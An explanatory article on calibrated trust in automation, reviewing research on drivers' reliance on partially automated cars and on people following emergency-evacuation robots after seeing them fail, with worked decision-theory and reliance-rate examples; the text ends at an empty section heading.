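# Designing autonomous vehicles and emergency-evacuation systems for appropriate human trust

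## What does it mean to trust a machine the right amount?

Calibrated trust, also called appropriate trust, is trust that matches what a machine can do in a given situation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, took up the idea in the 1980s to help operators who supervised automatic machinery. It now matters for people without an operator's training, such as a driver on a motorway whose car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. Another example is an office worker who hears a fire alarm and meets a robot in a smoky corridor, pointing away from the door she came in by.

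A driver in an automated car and an office worker guided by an evacuation robot both have to decide how far to let a machine act or choose for them, and neither can inspect it first. A driver who reads a message while the car closes on a stopped lorry has trusted it too much, as has a worker who follows the robot into a storeroom. People can also trust a machine too little, as when a driver switches off a system that would have braked in time, or a worker ignores the robot's correct directions and walks into smoke.

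### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Trust is a person's expectation that a machine will help them reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and risk. This definition follows Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), the review from which most later work takes its definition. Reliance is the behavior of letting the machine act or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish the two by describing a sequence in which a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust, which is an attitude. Trust then prompts an intention, which the person acts on only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still do the job by hand because setting up the controller would take too long. Conversely, the office worker may doubt the robot but follow it because she can see nothing else.

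In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* to mean overreliance on automation and *disuse* to mean neglect of automation that would have helped. They defined *use* as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off, and *abuse* as designers and managers automating a function without regard for how this affects the people left in charge of it. Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. In the 1990s, its navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, they describe some paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

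Overtrust and undertrust are the corresponding faults in attitude. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots* (2021), start from a 2018 definition, under which a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, or both. The part about harm is easy to overlook. A driver might know exactly how often his car loses its lane and still overtrust it, because he has never considered how much harm that could do at motorway speed.

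Aroyo and colleagues separate overtrust, which is actively crediting a machine with abilities it lacks, from complacency, which is a lapse in vigilance. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, and participants in the workshop behind the paper struggled to agree on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. One participant called it "a very strange concept", since it implies a scale of trust that extends beyond the desirable level.

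### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See did not think the right overall level of trust was enough. They described the match between trust and ability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the basic correspondence. On a graph with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below. (Lee and See call the lower region distrust.)

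Resolution is how precisely trust follows changes in capability. Suppose a car keeps its lane very well on a dry motorway and badly on a worn country road, but the driver trusts it almost equally on both. His trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average.

Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the steering and the braking to different degrees, depending on how well each works. If his trust also has high temporal specificity, it drops when snow starts to cover the lane markings, rather than after a month of bad drives.

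### Who must watch the road

How much a driver should trust a car also depends on which tasks it leaves to the driver. The industry describes this division of tasks with a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the engineering body SAE. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview by university and industry researchers, uses the scale's 2021 edition and puts the critical break between Levels 2 and 3.

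Through Level 2, the human is driving, however much the car does, and must watch the road at all times. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's constant supervision. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may stop watching while the system is on but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 car is a driverless vehicle, which needs no human driver within its permitted area and conditions. Level 5 would remove those limits.

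So a driver who looks away for a minute is misusing a Level 2 system but using a Level 3 system as intended, even if the road, the car's behavior and the driver's feelings are the same in both cases. This difference is why *Trust in automated vehicles* treats overtrust as the main safety problem at the lower levels and undertrust as the main problem, though a less serious one, at the higher levels.

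### When following is the better bet

Whether to rely on a machine in a given case is a decision under uncertainty, and decision theory has a standard rule for those: take the option with the higher expected payoff. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), apply it to people who receive a recommendation from an AI system and must choose between that and their own judgment. Where the thing to avoid is harm, the rule comes out like this:

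*Follow the machine if (chance that it is wrong) × (harm if it is wrong) is smaller than (chance that the alternative is wrong) × (harm if the alternative is wrong).*

Suppose the office worker's familiar door is clear 90% of the time in situations like hers, and a wrong choice is equally bad either way. If the robot is right 80% of the time, following it raises her chance of a blocked route from 10% to 20%. If the robot is right 95% of the time, following it cuts that chance to 5%. In both cases she may see the same machine, feel equally confident in it and walk down the same corridor. If she believes it is right 95% of the time, she is overtrusting the weaker robot and trusting the better one correctly.

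The break-even point here is 90%, and an error in trust changes what she should do only if it moves her estimate across that point. If she believes the better robot is right 99% of the time, she overtrusts it slightly but still makes the right choice. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad, since the better robot will mislead one follower in 20.

The accuracy the robot needs changes when one mistake is more harmful than the other. Suppose a blocked familiar door delays her by a minute, which counts as 1 unit of harm, while a mistake by the robot leaves her in a room with no other way out, which counts as 5. Using the familiar door then has an expected harm of 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Following a robot that is right 95% of the time has an expected harm of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so she should ignore it, even though it is right more often than the door is clear. She should rely on the robot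 only if it is right more than 98% of the time. A worker who knows both percentages but thinks the two mistakes are equally bad overtrusts the robot because she gets the harm part of the definition wrong.

If the 90% figure comes from ordinary days, the worker should revise it when she sees the robot pointing elsewhere, because the robot's direction is itself evidence about the door. Imagine 1,000 alarms in which exactly one of the two routes is open, and the familiar door is the open one in 900. A robot that is right 95% of the time will correctly turn people away from the door in 95 of the 100 cases where it is blocked, and wrongly in 45 of the 900 where it is clear. That makes 140 warnings, of which 68% are correct. A robot that is right 80% of the time will give 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its warnings are correct. The worker should still follow the better robot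 and ignore the weaker one, but each robot's warnings are correct much less often than its overall accuracy suggests. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse often begins this way, when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is and people stop responding after many false alarms.

The driver faces a different choice. Instead of relying on the system unsupervised, he can usually leave it on and keep watching, which is somewhat boring. Because a failure could kill someone, even a very small chance of one can make watching the better choice. Even an excellent car may therefore not be reliable enough for its driver to look away.

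### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a narrative review, sorts the substitutes into self-reports, behavior and physiological signals.

Researchers usually measure self-reported trust with questionnaires. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller's *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023) reviewed 96 papers on calibration and found that 16 used a scale published by Jian and colleagues in 2000. Other researchers asked a single question, which is quicker but less reliable.

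Researchers studying trust in cars often measure gaze, on the assumption that a driver who trusts the system should check on it less. In 2016 Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored the automation. Researchers also record when people intervene, for instance by taking the wheel, and in evacuation studies they can note who follows the robot. Physiological measures, such as skin conductance and brain activity, remain rare.

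These measures often give different results. Patton and Wickens, in *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), reviewed studies that recorded both trust and dependence on automation. They found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on the machine more. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but still complied with most of its requests, including some that damaged property. A designer who read only the questionnaires would have concluded that people had adjusted sensibly to the faults.

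Whether people follow a machine is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may rely on a machine just to save themselves effort. Someone in a fire may also go where a robot points because they have no better idea.

Even an accurate trust score would not measure calibration, because it contains no information about the machine. A rating of six out of seven could be too high or too low, depending on how good the system is. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a 2015 road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 people drove ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Trust scores climbed steeply after the first drive and leveled off after the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual, but the limits they had not met on the road dropped out of their understanding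 of the system, a loss that the trust scores did not show.

A person's general inclination to trust is no better a guide. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. One possible explanation, which Lee and See thought worth testing, is that trusting people adjust their trust better.

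### Counting right and wrong reliance

A more informative method is to record, for each case, whether the machine was right and whether the person relied on it. In the following invented example, a robot directs 100 people away from the door each of them meant to use. The robot is wrong when that door is clear.

| | Person follows | Person does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
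| Robot wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is the share of the robot's wrong directions that people followed, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The underreliance rate is the share of its correct directions that they refused, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Neither rate can be calculated from the compliance rate alone, because it counts all 86 people who followed the robot, whether it was right or wrong.

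Suppose a redesign makes the robot more persuasive. Trust ratings rise, and people follow 78 of its 80 correct directions and 19 of its 20 wrong ones. Underreliance falls to 2.5% and overreliance rises to 95%. A different redesign might make the robot's failures easier to spot, so that people follow 74 correct directions and only 5 wrong ones. Compliance drops from the original 86 to 79, and trust ratings may well drop too. But 89 people take an open route, compared with 78 in the original table and 79 with the persuasive robot.

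The original table also contains a puzzle that Guo and colleagues noticed in real experiments. If all 100 people had obeyed, 80 would have taken an open route, two more than actually did, which suggests that they should have followed more. Yet 14 of their 22 mistakes came from following a robot that was wrong, which suggests that they should have followed less.

Guo and colleagues resolve it by splitting the loss in two. People followed 86 times. If they had chosen the best 86 directions to follow, they would have followed all 80 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, and 94 would have taken an open route. Guo and colleagues call the gap between 78 and 94 discrimination loss, because it comes from people failing to tell the good directions from the bad. Only the remaining gap, from 94 to 100, comes from following too often. This split assumes that a perfect observer could have spotted every error.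 Where a failure leaves no visible sign, the best possible result is lower. On these numbers, a general warning to trust the robot less would do little good, but better cues to when it is wrong might help a lot.

The method depends on people first intending to go a different way from the one the robot indicates, as everyone in the example did. If a person already intends to use the robot's door, walking through it is not evidence that she relied on the robot. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) both make this point about AI advice. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only for cases where the person and the machine disagree.

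Experimenters who study AI advice usually ask people for a decision before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It suits desk work better than a fire evacuation, where people don't stop to record a first choice. They also counted 13 studies that reported an overreliance rate and only 8 that reported an underreliance rate, although a design can lower one rate by raising the other.

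### What 96 calibration studies measured

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed experiments, published up to early 2023, that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. Most of the experiments could not show whether they had succeeded. The most common method was to give one group a reliable system and another group a less reliable one, and to call trust calibrated if the reliable system received higher ratings. But people can rank two systems correctly and still overtrust both, for example if they think that a system with 90% accuracy is right 95% of the time and that one with 60% accuracy is right 85% of the time.

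Other researchers correlated people's trust in a machine with its reliability as that reliability changed. This comes closer to measuring whether people trust the machine the right amount, but Merritt and colleagues, who used the method, warned that a person whose trust swings widely may be overreacting to the changes.

Only 18 papers included a behavioral measure of reliance. Jensen and colleagues (2020), for example, asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking each image themselves or by handing it to an automated aid, and scored them on both speed and accuracy. The researchers had set the aid's reliability, so they could calculate the ideal number of images to delegate and count 18 as too many and 10 as too few. Wischnewski and colleagues think this method works well where people can accept or refuse help one case at a time. People in a self-driving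 car have fewer such choices, so a researcher may have little to observe except whether the driver takes over.

The 96 papers contained 61 laboratory studies and 40 online ones, but no field studies. Many used students or paid online participants, and the risk to any individual was low. Because trust by definition involves something to lose, this is a large gap in research that designers of cars and evacuation robots would like to use.

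The experiments do establish that people notice reliability but don't track it closely enough. Participants generally rated reliable systems above unreliable ones. In some studies, though, including the one by Jensen and colleagues, they rated poor systems too high and good ones too low, which is the weak resolution that Lee and See described. Reactions to change were also uneven. In one experiment, users judged a system that fell from perfect reliability to 80% to be worse than one that had been at 80% all along, while systems that improved did not get full credit for it.

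### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Critics in 2026 have challenged the goal of appropriate trust on several grounds. Raees and Papangelis want researchers to measure appropriate reliance directly instead of using trust scores as evidence. A person can report high trust in a system that tends to agree with them without showing that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues use a questionnaire to measure trust but reject the idea that higher scores are better. They surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and for payments, and compared scores on a standard trust scale with plain descriptions such as "I mostly trust it". They consider moderate-to-high scores healthy and think "I trust it completely" may indicate overtrust. This is a useful corrective for a company that tracks trust as it would customer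 satisfaction. However, they chose the healthy range on conceptual grounds. Respondents had watched a short video about each technology, and the researchers did not compare their answers with how often such systems fail, so the study cannot show whose trust was too high.

Benk and Sokol, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), go further and question calibration itself. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where the options and their possible consequences are known, and large worlds, where some of them are not. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the fog with a storm coming, and an AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter on that path, slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was perfectly calibrated on the question of length, but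 that was the wrong question to ask. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience instead of relying on the tool. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful in small worlds. They consider the framework of Guo and colleagues sound there but limited, because it applies only once somebody has settled what the options and payoffs are.

Escape routes and motorway lanes are closer to a small world than the hiker's mountain is. An investigator can usually establish afterwards which door was clear, or whether there was a lorry in the lane, so "right" and "wrong" have fairly firm meanings and the counts in a table like the one above make sense. The criticism applies more strongly to the list of options, because people can do more than obey or ignore the machine. The office worker can also feel a door for heat, shout to a colleague, or follow the robot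 for ten meters and turn round if the smoke thickens. The driver can slow down. An experiment that records only whether people obeyed will miss most of these responses and can misclassify a cautious person as overtrusting.

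## Will people follow an emergency robot that has already failed?

In 2016 a team at Georgia Tech reported that people followed a robot through a smoky building minutes after watching it lose its way. The result surprised the researchers, because in their online simulations a robot's mistakes had made people much less willing to follow it. Members of the same team have run most of the experiments since then but have not fully explained the difference.

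### The 2016 experiment

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there. They didn't mention an emergency but, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they did say they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, so participants had some reason to notice whether it did.

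A hidden researcher drove the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In the main study, it took 13 of the 26 participants straight to the conference room. It led the other 13 into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

Once the participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the participant opened the door to see smoke and the robot, now bright with red lights and pointing with its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

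*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reported that all 26 people followed the robot. But each group had only 13 people, too few to show that everyone would. If one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18.

### Worse failures

The other 16 volunteers met a robot that failed more seriously. For five of them, it stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. All five followed it in the emergency, according to Computerworld. Another five met a robot that stayed where it was, which Wagner calls an immobilized robot in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. For the last six, the robot pointed during the emergency toward a dark room with furniture in the way. Two followed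 its directions and, according to Gizmodo, squeezed past the furniture. Two others stood beside the robot and waited.

In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the figures in the other accounts from these totals gives the outcomes those accounts leave out.

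| What the robot did | People | Followed | Waited with robot | Left by marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided well beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "Broke down" beforehand | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stayed in place | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, write that 27 of the 29 people who had seen some failure "followed or stood by" the robot, while the table has 26. Their wording also combines people who waited and people who obeyed, although someone standing in a smoky corridor may have been unsure what to do.

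Only the six people in the bottom group received plainly wrong directions, and two of them overrelied on the robot. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of overreliance anywhere between about 4% and 78%. In the main study the robot pointed to a real exit, so the 26 out of 26 result measures compliance and is not direct evidence of overreliance.

Most participants said afterwards that they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. When asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Some said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and several attributed the risk to the experiment.

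### Online, mistakes did put people off

The team had expected something else because of its earlier simulations, which used virtual mazes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them two mazes to escape from. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot could reach the exit in 30 seconds. One bad robot explored many wrong routes and took 90 seconds, and another drove to a corner with no exit and stopped.

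Reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed poorly. People who said they trusted the robot also tended to choose to use it, with a correlation of 0.745.

The size of the effect depended on what was at stake. When people could earn up to a dollar extra for getting out quickly, a failure reduced the number who chose the robot again by 30%. When they instead imagined an emergency that they would survive only by finding the exit in time, the reduction was 50%. The effect may have been smaller with the bonus because some people, judging by their comments, no longer trusted the robot but thought that a bad guide was better than none.

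A later simulation resembled the smoke experiment much more closely. A robot met each participant at the entrance to a virtual office building, took either a direct or a roundabout route to a meeting room, and reappeared when an emergency began. Wagner and colleagues write that participants were much less likely to report trusting the robot, or to follow it, after it had taken the roundabout route. The smoke experiment was an attempt to recreate this simulation in a real corridor with real smoke, but the roundabout route no longer had this effect.

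Participants in the corridor probably understood the robot's signals as well as people online did. *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard) had compared how well people understood directions from virtual, remote and physically present robots, and Wagner's slides describe the results as consistent across all three.

The maze researchers also had trouble making failures people would recognize. In pilot tests, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except the exit. Others watched a robot run repeatedly into a wall and did not realize it had failed. The team dropped these failures from the main experiments, which therefore measured the effect of errors that people could easily see. A robot that fails less obviously may lose much less trust.

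### Leading people or handing them on

People tend to leave a building through the door they entered, and if enough of them do, the crush there can be fatal. A useful evacuation robot would therefore have to draw people away from a familiar exit, and sometimes away from everyone else. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) compared two ways of doing this in a simulated office with 480 online participants.

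One approach, which the researchers call shepherding, is for a single robot to lead people all the way to the exit. In the simulation, the robot waited at the door of the meeting room, and if the participant didn't follow, it stopped or came closer.

The other is to hand people from one robot to the next. Several robots take up fixed positions at junctions, and each points to the next robot or to the exit. The simulation used three, with the first outside the meeting room, pointing along the corridor to the second. Such robots are easier to build because they don't have to travel far or climb stairs. But people have no guide between robots, and Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that they may not be able to see the next robot.

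Before the emergency, half the participants watched the robot drive a figure eight around an office on the way to the meeting. Then a 40-second countdown began. Half the participants also saw a crowd of animated people running the opposite way from the robot's directions. The two exits were equally far away and both were out of sight. With about 60 people in each group, these are the percentages who followed the robot:

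| Robot's method and record | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Hands on, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Hands on, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

The 2% and 3% in the bottom right are one person and two people, respectively. Nearly everyone else in those groups, 87% and 90%, ran with the crowd.

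With no crowd, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. With a crowd, the drop was 33 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. People seem to have held the mistake against the robot mainly when they had somebody else to follow. This may be part of the reason the 2016 participants, who met the robot alone, were so forgiving. Another possible reason is that many people didn't think the robot had done much wrong. In a pilot test, only 64% rated its guidance as bad after the figure eight.

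The study does not show whether people trusted the robot too much or too little, because both directions led to an exit. Running with a crowd is also reasonable if the people in it might know something.

### Physical robots in 2023

Four years later the researchers tried both methods in a real building. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, some alone and some in groups, while a robot offered to take them to a distant, less familiar exit. Overall, 95.28% followed. (That is 101 people out of 106, so the percentage seems to leave out a few of the 112.)

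A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), describes the procedure for 14 of the people who met a leading robot alone. The researchers paid each person $50 and told them the study involved a robot. An experimenter remotely steered the robot as it led the participant to a cubicle to read a paper. Four minutes later the alarm sounded, and the robot turned to the door and gestured toward it with its arms. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot when they could have left by the door they knew.

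Handing people from one robot to the next worked far better here than it had online. The multi-robot approach also produced shorter total evacuation times, although people waited about equally long before setting off. So few people refused to follow the robots in the whole study that the pointing robots are very unlikely to have done as badly as the 27% in the simulation. One plausible reason is that a robot waving its arms is harder to overlook in a corridor than in a browser window, though the building and the payment also differed.

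In the companion paper's procedure, the robot guided people competently before the alarm, and the study mainly compared individuals with groups and one method of guidance with the other. The 2023 study therefore gives much firmer evidence that people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit, but it adds little on whether they will follow one that has already failed. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also lists harder tests that the team planned, in which the robot changes its directions halfway, sends people through a closed door, tells them to stay put, or is openly ignored by the experimenters' accomplices.

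### Virtual fires and shootings

No ethics board would let researchers put people in real danger, and a staged emergency is hard to make convincing. Researchers at UC Merced and Penn State have therefore turned to virtual reality, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains why. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an active-shooter scenario that addresses several weaknesses of the earlier experiments.

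The participant first meets a physical robot in the laboratory, then puts on a headset and sees a virtual copy of the room and robot. The robot takes her on a tour of a virtual university building. It tells her that she can go anywhere and use any visible exit at any time, and it follows her while she explores for two minutes. The researchers included these steps to rule out the possibility that she followed the robot later because the simulation seemed to require it.

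In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then gunfire breaks out, a virtual bystander dies in front of the participant, and a window shatters beside her. The robot gives a series of bad recommendations. It suggests hiding when exits are nearby, and finally tries to lead her toward a distant exit near the shooter, although she has seen other people escape through closer ones. In a comparison group, the robot announces the emergency and shuts down.

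This is a better test of overreliance than the smoke experiment because the robot is wrong, the better option is visible, and the comparison group shows what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues write that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier studies with real robots. They don't report how often people followed the robot.

The only evidence for the size of the effect is Holbrook's own statements in *How I AI*, an interview on UC Merced's website. Holbrook describes "incredible amounts of overconformity and overtrust", with robots leading people past clearly marked exits. The laboratory also stages virtual fires with heat and the smell of burning, and Holbrook says that in one study over half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

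The interview does not give the number of participants or how many would have delayed without a robot. The second number matters because people are often slow to leave. The companion paper to the 2023 study cites a model of disaster behavior in which about 75% of people initially do nothing. If that many would have delayed without a robot, the fact that over half delayed with one would not be evidence that the robot held anyone back.

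### Why did people follow?

The Georgia Tech researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure, whom people are more likely to obey when an emergency gives them little time to think. The experiment did not test this, because every participant met a robot with the same label, with no comparison such as an unmarked robot or a plain sign. The people who waited beside the robot when it pointed at a dark room may have been deferring to it. In the 2019 simulation, though, a running crowd easily outweighed any authority the robot had.

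Time pressure alone is a weak explanation, because only the online participants had a countdown on the screen, and they did react to the robot's mistakes. Real smoke and noise may still have affected people in a way that a countdown does not. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline narrows attention to the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot pointed to. If so, many participants never chose between two exits, and it is doubtful that their behavior had much to do with trust.

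A difference in procedure could also have mattered. Participants in the mazes and the virtual office had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, but nobody asked participants in the corridor. Unlike a robot that is already pointing the way, a direct question invites people to think about how the robot has performed so far. The 2019 simulation loosely fits this idea, since it had no such question and an earlier mistake had only a modest effect when there was no crowd. None of these studies tested the idea by adding the question to a physical experiment.

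According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Wagner's impression was that people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Robinette told Computerworld that people seem to trust a robot with any task it says it can do. The "Emergency Guide Robot" label on the robot's side could have encouraged this trust by suggesting that the robot would be good in emergencies even if it was poor at finding conference rooms.

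Participants may also have followed the robot because they felt safe. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, and the 2016 paper raises the possibility that they knew they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. This explanation is hard to dismiss but incomplete. Wagner and colleagues report that people followed the robot whether or not they had found the scenario realistic, and many online participants abandoned bad robots even though they were sitting safely at their computers.

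Booth and colleagues (2017) studied people who did not know that they were in an experiment, and so could not have assumed that an experimenter was keeping them safe. The researchers sent a robot to the locked doors of a student dormitory to ask passers-by to let it in. About 70% of groups did so, as did about 80% of individuals when the robot posed as a food-delivery machine. Fifteen people thought that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. However, these people may also have been acting out of politeness, and opening a door differs from walking through smoke.

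### Was following the robot unreasonable?

Following the robot was probably not a mistake for most of the 2016 participants. They had just opened a door onto the smoky hallway they had come in through. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that they might have thought the robot was sending them to the best exit because the fire was near the door they had used. Suppose the smoke made a participant think that her original route had only a 60% chance of being clear. If wrongly following the robot and wrongly ignoring it would be equally bad, then under the decision rule she should follow any robot that she thinks is right more than 60% of the time.

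The robot's earlier mistake should have lowered her estimate, but it is not obvious by how much. Circling in the wrong room is evidence of poor navigation, but knowing which exit is clear is a different ability, and a building's alarm system could in principle send that information to a robot that navigates badly. Designers also want evacuation robots to direct people away from a familiar door when it is dangerous, and for that they need people to follow the robot.

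The five who followed a robot after an experimenter had said it was broken are harder to defend. They may have thought somebody had repaired it, since it was now lit up and pointing. The clearest case of overreliance in the experiment is the two who followed the robot's directions to a dark, blocked room even though they could see that warning for themselves.

The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers as finding it "concerning" that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after it had made mistakes in a related task. The researchers concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The second requirement seems sound even if the participants behaved sensibly, because a person in a corridor has no other way to know that the robot isn't working properly.

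### From a staged emergency to a real one

Wagner's 2021 review argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in a real evacuation, where people may be frightened, confused and less able to judge the robot's performance. The review calls for physical experiments to check the results of simulations. The evidence so far supports this caution. When experiments moved from simulations to a physical corridor, the finding about a robot's earlier mistakes reversed, and robots that hand evacuees off were much more successful.

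However, using a physical robot does not guarantee that most people will follow it. The same review describes an experiment by Boukas and colleagues (2015), the only one Wagner knew of outside the team's own research that used a physical evacuation robot and human participants. The robot improved evacuation times in a simulated evacuation but influenced only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. The review gives no reason for the low figure. The rates above 90% come from one group of collaborators, whose participants had usually agreed in advance to be guided by a robot and had already followed it once that day.

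Age and background may matter less than that prior agreement. The 2016 volunteers were mostly students, but the 14 people in the companion paper ranged from 20 to 65 and most of them also followed the robot. Office workers in a real fire would not have spent the previous ten minutes doing what a robot told them. They would have colleagues to look for and bags to fetch, and they might see a crowd heading for the main door. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) study how robots should evacuate people who do not fully comply because they panic or have other priorities.

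## Why do drivers stop watching a car that usually drives well?

Many of the people who followed a robot through smoke had just seen it get lost. A driver using partial automation seldom sees a failure like that. His car has kept its lane for weeks. He must still watch the road at all times, although in a typical week nothing he sees requires him to act.

### How attention drifts

Watching a machine do a job well is dull. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) notes that people find it hard to stay vigilant even for short periods when they supervise automation. Some drivers pick up a phone, while others keep facing the road as their minds wander, which is harder to notice, even for the driver.

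Because failures are rare, a lapse in attention usually does no harm. A driver who glances at a message and looks up to find the car still in its lane may glance away for a little longer next time.

Each uneventful mile raises a driver's trust in the car. Some of that increase is justified, because a clean record is evidence that the car is good, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles on average, at unpredictable moments, and each owner drives 1,000 miles a month. About 90% of owners will not have to intervene in the first month. If the car were ten times as reliable, the figure would be 99%, so an owner can't tell from one clean month which of these cars he has. After five months, 61% of owners of the less reliable car will still never have had to intervene.

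A driver can also cover many miles in a narrow range of situations. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers should count the different situations a driver has met rather than the distance covered. A commuter who has driven the same stretch of motorway 200 times knows a lot about how the car behaves there but very little about how it behaves at roadworks.

The same overview notes that other activities keep drivers from observing the system. Drivers looking at their phones therefore miss small errors, such as late braking or a drift toward the line, that might have lowered their trust. When a serious failure occurs, they have to notice it, understand the traffic around them, put their hands on the wheel and choose what to do, possibly within a couple of seconds.

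### Why a better car can have a less ready driver

In 1983 Bainbridge called it one of the "ironies of automation" that the more advanced a control system is, the more it depends on the person supervising it. A simple formula shows why this matters for a supervised car.

*Crashes = failures that need the driver × share of those failures that the driver misses*

Here are some invented figures for a million miles of driving:

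| Car and driver | Failures that need the driver | Share missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker car, alert driver | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Better car, equally alert driver | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Better car, less alert driver | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Better car, driver hardly watching | 100 | 30% | 30 |

An engineer who makes the car fail a tenth as often would hope to move from the top row to the one below it. But if drivers relax enough to miss ten times the share of the remaining failures, the car will crash as often as before, and if they relax further, it will crash more often than before.

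Greater reliability can therefore make each remaining failure more dangerous without making driving more dangerous overall. Total crashes rise only if the share of failures that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. Most experiments measure how ready drivers are, which affects the share they miss. These measurements aren't enough to estimate total crashes, which also depend on how often cars fail on real roads.

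### Trust falls after a failure and then comes back

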